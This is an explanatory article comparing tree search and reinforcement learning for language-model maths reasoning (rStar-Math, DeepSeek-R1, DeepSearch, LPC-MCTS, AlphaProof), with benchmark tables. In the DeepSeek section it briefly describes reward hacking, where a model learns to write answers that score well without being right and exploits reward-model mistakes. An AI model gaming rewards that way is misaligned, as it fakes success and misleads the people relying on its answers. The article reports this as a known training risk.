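- Gumbel sampling picks the candidates. The program adds a random number to the logarithm of each step's probability and keeps the steps with the highest totals. Likely steps usually get in, but unlikely ones have a chance, and no step appears twice.
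- Sequential halving compares them. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation, and the program drops the worst four. The remaining four get two each, and it drops two more. The last two get four each, and the better one becomes the next step.

Every candidate therefore gets some attention, and most of the budget goes to the close contests. The results below are averages over several settings at each budget:

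| Task and budget (tokens) | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K, 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K, 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game of 24, 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game of 24, 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

The fall on GSM8K is clear, but the fall on the Game of 24 is close in size to the variation between settings. In a separate GSM8K test, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Removing sequential halving lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7 points.

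ReSCALE stopped the decline, but more than doubling the medium budget raised its GSM8K score by only half a point. Its advantage over sampling is also doubtful. Ugadiarov and colleagues compared it with best-of-32, which scored 53.4% on GSM8K. In the 2023 tests, choosing the single highest-scoring chain also gave about 54%, even with 100 chains, but adding up the scores of chains that reached the same answer gave 62.7% with about 10,000 tokens. ReSCALE scored 58.4% with a larger budget, the same base model and similar training. The two studies trained their scorers separately, so the comparison is rough, but best-of-N was probably too weak a baseline.

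### How rStar-Math trained its models

TS-LLM used only one round of retraining, with a weak model. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research Asia, used four rounds and 747,000 maths problems with known answers. Its main policy model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model already specialized in mathematics.

Each step in rStar-Math consists of a short explanation, written as a comment, and a piece of Python code. When the policy model proposes a step, rStar-Math runs its code together with the code from all earlier steps and discards the step if the code fails. This catches undefined variables and broken formulas, but not faulty reasoning in code that runs. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the fourth corner of a parallelogram with corners (5, 3), (6, 8) and (7, 4), where the fourth corner's x must be greater than 7. The model's first code ran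 without error but gave (6, −1). In a later step, the model changed the formula because 6 is not greater than 7, and got the right point, (8, 9). Guan and colleagues had not trained or prompted the model to correct itself in this way.

Each step's value, called its Q-value, is the average score of the rollouts that pass through it. A rollout scores 1 for a right answer and -1 for a wrong one, so a step with six successes and two failures has a Q-value of 4/8, or 0.5. With 16 rollouts per problem, many steps get only a few visits, so their Q-values are noisy. They can usually separate a good step from a bad one, but they don't reliably distinguish a step worth 0.5 from one worth 0.6.

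Guan and colleagues therefore trained their process reward model on comparisons, and called it a process preference model. At each point in a solution, they took the two candidates with the highest Q-values that led to a right answer and the two with the lowest that led to a wrong one. This makes four pairs of a better and a worse step, normally with the same steps before them. For each pair, training minimizes

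loss = −log σ( r(better) − r(worse) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and r is the model's score. If the better step scores 0.8 and the worse one 0.3, the loss is 0.47. With the scores the other way round, it is 0.97. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the model never has to reproduce a noisy Q-value.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses when comparing candidates in pairs helps. Subtracting one candidate's score from another's removes any effect that shifts all the scores for a problem equally, such as the problem's difficulty. But the differences can be harder to estimate than the scores themselves, and the paper proves, for a simple class of models, that neither pairwise comparison nor separate scoring is always better. It also notes that earlier experiments had mixed results. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that training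 on pairs lowered the share of wrong steps a model accepted from 67.3% to 61.8%.

### Four rounds

In each round, the program searched for solutions to the 747,000 problems. For every problem it solved, it kept the two correct trajectories with the highest average Q-values. Guan and colleagues then trained a new policy model on these trajectories, starting again from the original Qwen model, and trained a new preference model on the pairs.

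The first round used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with 236 billion parameters, because the small model was too weak to produce good data. This round ran eight rollouts per problem. The second round used the newly trained 7B model with 16 rollouts, which made the Q-values reliable enough to train a useful preference model. The preference model guided the search from the third round on. In the fourth round, the program ran 64 or 128 extra rollouts on problems it had not yet solved.

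The table shows how many training problems the search solved in each round and how the resulting models did on two tests. MATH here means MATH-500. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a demanding American competition for high school students.

| Round | Training problems solved | Olympiad-level ones solved | MATH, policy alone | MATH, with search | AIME 2024, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2% | 21.0% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 10.0% |
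| 2 | 66.6% | 56.0% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 62.2% | 75.8% | 87.0% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 80.6% | 78.4% | 89.4% | 50.0% |

The biggest jump in test results came in round two, with the first reliable preference model. Guan and colleagues confirmed the preference model's importance by pairing the first round's policy model with later preference models. With the final one, that policy scored 87.0% on MATH, only 2.4 points below the full system. They stopped after round four because most of the remaining problems seemed to be faulty. Of the 20 they checked by hand, 19 had a wrong answer in the dataset.

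### Where the gain came from

The final system raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 58.8% to 89.4% on MATH, but much of that gain was already there before any search at test time:

| Version | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.8% | 0% |
| Trained policy, one answer | 78.4% | 26.7% |
| Best-of-N with an outcome reward model | 82.6% | 26.7% |
| MCTS, process reward model trained on Q-values | 88.2% | 46.7% |
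| MCTS, process preference model | 89.4% | 50.0% |

Training the policy accounts for almost two thirds of the gain on MATH and just over half on AIME. Search contributed to this part of the gain too, by producing the training data. The same base model reached 78.4% on MATH and 26.7% on AIME when Guan and colleagues trained it on solutions from search, but only 73.4% and 13.3% when they trained it on solutions from rejection sampling. In TS-LLM's single round, the same kind of comparison had shown a difference of only 0.4 points. Guan and colleagues' policy training slightly lowered accuracy on easy problems, from 91.6% to 89.7% on GSM8K.

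Training on pairs instead of Q-values added 1.2 points on MATH and one more solved problem on AIME, so it was a minor part of the gain. The larger gain came from moving from best-of-N to MCTS, but that change added both search and a model that scores individual steps. The paper has no result for best-of-N with the preference model, which would have separated their effects.

The methods also used unequal amounts of compute. The search and best-of-N both produced eight complete solutions per problem on MATH and 16 on AIME, but the search considered 32 candidates at every step, while best-of-N only has to write the complete solutions. The search generated an average of 5,453 tokens per trajectory on MATH and 15,693 on AIME, or roughly 44,000 and 250,000 tokens per problem.

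A stronger version of best-of-N, which used a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model to choose among answers from Qwen's own fine-tuned 7B model, scored 88.4% on MATH, one point below rStar-Math. On AIME it scored 26.7%, against 50.0% for rStar-Math. The case for step-by-step search is therefore much stronger on the hardest problems, though the AIME gap is seven of the test's 30 problems.

With 64 trajectories per problem, rStar-Math's 7B model reached 90.0% on MATH and 53.3% on AIME. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 90.0% and 56.7% at the time. But the gains from more search were levelling off. Going from 8 to 64 trajectories added 0.6 points on MATH. Going from 16 to 64 solved one more AIME problem and brought token use to about a million per problem.

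### Help from larger models

The paper says these results were achieved "without distillation from superior models", meaning that the small model did not learn by copying a stronger one. Guan and colleagues kept that wording in the version published at ICML later in 2025. The description is accurate for the last three rounds, in which the 7B models generated their own solutions. But the first round's policy learned from solutions generated by the 236B model, which was stronger at math at that point, scoring 75.3% on MATH against the small model's 58.8%. Producing that data took about two weeks on 80 H100 GPUs. GPT-4 also wrote some of the competition-style problems, and Guan and colleagues kept only those for which at least three of GPT-4's ten attempted solutions agreed.

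The small model later overtook its first teacher. Its policy alone scored 75.8% on MATH by round three and 78.4% by round four. However, each round depended on problems with known answers. Guan and colleagues suggest that test cases could replace known answers for code, and that general reasoning would need human labels or a second language model to check the answers.

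## Why did models trained by reinforcement learning overtake tree search, and can search still help them?

In January 2025, the same month as rStar-Math, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. R1 scored much higher than rStar-Math without any search program. Researchers have since added tree search to the training of such models, with small gains so far. Search has done better in formal mathematics, where software can check every step.

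### Learning from whole answers

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, which shows the method in its simplest form. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and used GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a cycle with three parts:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question, each up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 late in training).
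2. A program scores the answers by fixed rules. It compares a maths answer with the known one, or runs code against tests. It also gives credit for putting the reasoning between the required tags.
3. Training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far one update can change the model.

The size of the push depends on an answer's advantage:

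advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and we ignore the credit for format, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

PPO, the older algorithm, normally trains a second model of about the same size, called a value function, to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so DeepSeek didn't need a value function, which had been the hardest part of tree search to get right. However, the feedback is crude because every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces the mistaken steps in a correct answer along with the good ones.

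DeepSeek also avoided trained reward models for reasoning problems because of reward hacking, in which a model learns to write answers that score well without being right. It did use reward models for general requests, which no simple rule can check. In R1's final stage, it added them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

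R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, according to the first version of the paper. The revised version reports a final accuracy of 77.9%. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of readable examples and added more rounds of training afterward.

### Trying and rejecting ideas in one text

As training went on, R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and it began to recheck earlier steps and try other approaches, although nobody had programmed it to do so. In an example from *DeepSeek-R1*, an intermediate version of the model had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation, then wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the original equation.

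In a tree search, a program determines when to abandon a line of reasoning, and the designer fixes in advance how much text counts as a step. R1 determines both as it generates text. Its failed attempts also stay in the text, so the next attempt can draw on what went wrong, whereas a new branch in a tree normally contains only the steps on its own path. But R1 may fail to detect a mistake, and a bad idea left in the text can lead to further errors.

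The two approaches also use rewards differently, as Wei and colleagues explain. In search, a reward guides the work on one problem and leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, it changes the model's parameters, so practice on one problem can help with others. That probably explains much of R1's advantage, because DeepSeek did the exploration once, during training, while a search program has to explore again for every question.

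### The same base model, two methods

DeepSeek also trained smaller models to imitate R1, which is called distillation. One of them started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same base model as rStar-Math.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| rStar-Math 7B, 64 trajectories | 53.3% | 90.0% |
| Distilled 7B, one answer | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Distilled 7B, vote over 64 answers | 83.3% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on a 32B model, one answer | 47.0% | 91.6% |
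| Distilled 32B, one answer | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| R1, one answer | 79.8% | 97.3% |

The 2.2-point gap between the 7B models on AIME is less than one problem out of 30, but rStar-Math used about a million tokens per problem, while the distilled model wrote a single answer of at most 32,768 tokens. When the distilled model wrote 64 answers and took a vote, it scored 83.3%, about nine problems more than rStar-Math. Those answers could take up to 2.1 million tokens, so the two models may not have used the same number of tokens. But rStar-Math probably wouldn't have caught up with more tokens, since its gains from more search were already levelling off.

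This does not show that reinforcement learning is the better way to train a small model, because the distilled 7B model went through none itself. DeepSeek trained it on about 600,000 reasoning solutions and 200,000 other examples, prepared with models nearly 100 times its size. rStar-Math had relied on a larger model's solutions only in its first round. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32B model for over 10,000 steps, the model scored 47.0% on AIME, below what rStar-Math had reached with a much smaller model and search. DeepSeek concluded that small models do better by learning from a large one.

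### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

DeepSeek had tried MCTS early in the project. It prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags and searched over those steps using a value model. It then trained both models on the results and repeated the cycle, much as in AlphaZero.

DeepSeek ran into two problems when it scaled up training with MCTS. Because text has so many possible continuations, DeepSeek limited how many the search could add at each node, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value model to judge individual steps. MCTS could still improve answers when it had a ready-made value model, but repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the models.

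DeepSeek had separate objections to process reward models. In general reasoning, steps are hard to define, and checking whether an intermediate step is correct is harder. Labels from other models may be unreliable, and human labelling is too slow to scale up. The policy also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Process reward models were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits were too small to justify the extra computation.

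The paper gives no scores for either attempt, so readers can't tell how close they came. DeepSeek also cautions that these methods may still be able to produce good reasoning models, even though its own attempts failed. rStar-Math supports this possibility, because its models kept improving over four rounds of search and training, though it needed maths problems with known answers.

### What the rStar team did next

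Several researchers who worked on rStar-Math then turned to reinforcement learning. *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14B model that uses a Python interpreter instead of MCTS. The model writes some reasoning, runs code, reads the output and continues in the same text.

In one example, the model had to find the least prime p for which some number of the form n⁴ + 1 is divisible by p², and then the smallest n that works for that p. Its code returned p = 17 and n = 110. The model then ran a second program to check that 110⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². Running code gives exact feedback on a calculation, but it doesn't show whether the model chose the right calculation.

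Ordinary GRPO worked less well here because a correct final answer earned the full reward even if the model had written broken code along the way. In one 14B model, the share of faulty code calls within correct answers stopped falling at about 10%. Shang and colleagues sampled more answers than they needed, then favored correct answers with few code or formatting errors and chose randomly among the incorrect ones. They were still selecting among alternatives, but these were complete answers, so they did not have to judge unfinished ones.

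Training took 510 steps, or one week on 64 GPUs. The model scored 80.6% on AIME 2024 and 69.8% on AIME 2025, against 79.8% and 70.0% for R1, which has nearly 50 times as many parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model had trained only on examples of following instructions, calling tools and formatting answers, not on a reasoning model's solutions. Its scores make it less likely that DeepSeek's 47.0% is a limit on what reinforcement learning can do for smaller models. However, the interpreter and the different starting model may account for much of the improvement.

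### Search during training

GRPO can't learn from a problem if every sampled answer is wrong. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) used MCTS during training to look for solutions to such problems. The trained model answers new questions without search.

They started from a 1.5B reasoning model that had already been through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They selected training problems that it solved less than a quarter of the time and built a search tree for each, with three main changes to the usual method:

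- **Where to search next.** Instead of working down from the root each time, DeepSearch compares all the unexpanded nodes in the tree at once and picks one whose parent has a high value, with a small bonus for depth.
- **What to learn from failure.** If every path is wrong, the program picks the one in which the model was most confident and trains the model against it.
- **How to share out credit.** A result counts for more at later steps. In a ten-step solution, the second step gets 0.2 of the final reward and the ninth gets 0.9.

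The researchers also stored correct solutions so that the program did not have to search for them again. The table compares DeepSearch with continuing the ordinary training, using average scores over six maths tests.

| Further training | GPU hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70% |
| Ordinary, 325 steps | 326 | 61.78% |
| Ordinary, 785 steps | 789 | 62.08% |
| Ordinary, 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02% |
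| DeepSearch, 50 steps | 330 | 62.95% |

Wu and colleagues say that DeepSearch used 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than the longest run of ordinary training. But an ordinary run of 789 GPU hours scored slightly higher than the longest one, and DeepSearch used only 2.4 times fewer hours than that run. By 789 hours, ordinary training had nearly stopped improving the model, and search raised the score by about another point.

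A basic version of MCTS lowered the average to 60.27%, although the paper's text calls this a "limited improvement". Better rules for updating values and assigning credit raised it to 62.32%, and the new way of choosing nodes added the rest of the gain. Search was also slow, taking about 18 minutes to build a single tree on very hard problems. The result is encouraging, but the gain was small, was shown on only one small model, and depended on getting several details right.

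### One idea in different words

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* that tree-based training often gains little over GRPO and similar methods. They attribute this partly to the visit counts in UCT. In one of their trees, branches A and B were worded differently but used the same substitution and reached the same quadratic equation, while branch C took another approach. The search had visited A eight times and B and C once each. UCT therefore gave B and C the same exploration bonus, even though the search had already explored B's idea in A.

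Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that if every inferior idea comes in m wordings, a search that counts each wording separately eventually wastes about m times as much effort on them as a search that keeps one shared count per idea.

SSDP handled duplicates by merging similar steps, which risked discarding useful branches. The new method, LPC-MCTS, keeps all the branches and changes only how visits are counted. It adds a small "coin-flipping network" to the policy model. Each time this network receives the model's internal representation of a piece of text, it must predict a new random list of +1s and −1s. Since the lists are random, its best prediction is the average of the lists it has already been given for that representation. After one visit, every entry in the average is +1 or −1, so the mean square is 1. After four visits, the entries partly cancel and the mean square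 is about 1/4. Dividing 1 by the mean square gives an estimated visit count, which similar representations tend to share.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and the second row gives the best of three versions that encourage exploration without a tree.

| Training | Answering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | One answer | 21.63% | 51.96% |
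| DAPO with exploration | One answer | 23.92% | 53.83% |
| Standard MCTS | One answer | 22.33% | 53.29% |
| LPC-MCTS | One answer | 24.25% | 54.00% |
| DAPO | Standard MCTS | 27.54% | 59.67% |
| Standard MCTS | Standard MCTS | 27.83% | 62.13% |
| LPC-MCTS | LPC-MCTS | 32.79% | 66.50% |

LPC-MCTS beat standard MCTS by 4.96 and 4.37 points when the researchers used each method for both training and answering. But most of that gain came from searching at answer time. When the models gave one answer without search, those trained with LPC-MCTS scored only 0.33 and 0.17 points higher than those trained with the best method that didn't use a tree.

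The results with search at answer time also used more computation. The search generates many answers and rewards those that agree with the majority, so it already includes a form of voting. The main results do not include a simple majority vote over separately sampled answers, so it is hard to tell how much the tree contributes.

The new count also may not work quite as intended. The network stops learning before the model answers test questions, so its counts then reflect how familiar an idea was in training, not how often the current search has tried it. Sharing between branches was weak too, as 16 updates on one branch raised the counts for other branches with the same idea by only 5.5%. Still, using the new counts at answer time improved accuracy by 3.79 and 2.71 points with the same trained models, so they do seem to help the search.

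The gains were smaller, at 2.26 and 1.71 points, on questions that required looking up documents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these questions leave less to explore, since the search found about two distinct first steps on average, compared with four in maths.

### Exact feedback from a proof checker

Wei and colleagues consider tree search most effective where a program can reliably check the result, and formal proof is the clearest case. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in the programming language Lean. Its neural network suggests proof steps and estimates how many more the proof will need. An AlphaZero-style search tries the suggestions, and Lean rejects any invalid step, so the search never builds on one, though it can still spend time on valid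 steps that don't help. Raising the search budget from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's TPU chips increased the share of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems solved from 33.2% to 43.7%. Further reinforcement learning on variants of each problem raised it to 58.3%, using 500 TPU-days per problem. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems this way, taking two to three days for each, after experts had translated them into Lean by hand.

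### What developers disclose

Developers say little about whether their recent models use explicit search. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) mentions "parallel thinking" that tests several hypotheses at once, and Google describes the later Gemini 3 Deep Think in similar terms. This could describe a tree search, a set of separate chains or some other method. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, OpenAI credits its work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which neither confirms nor rules out explicit search.
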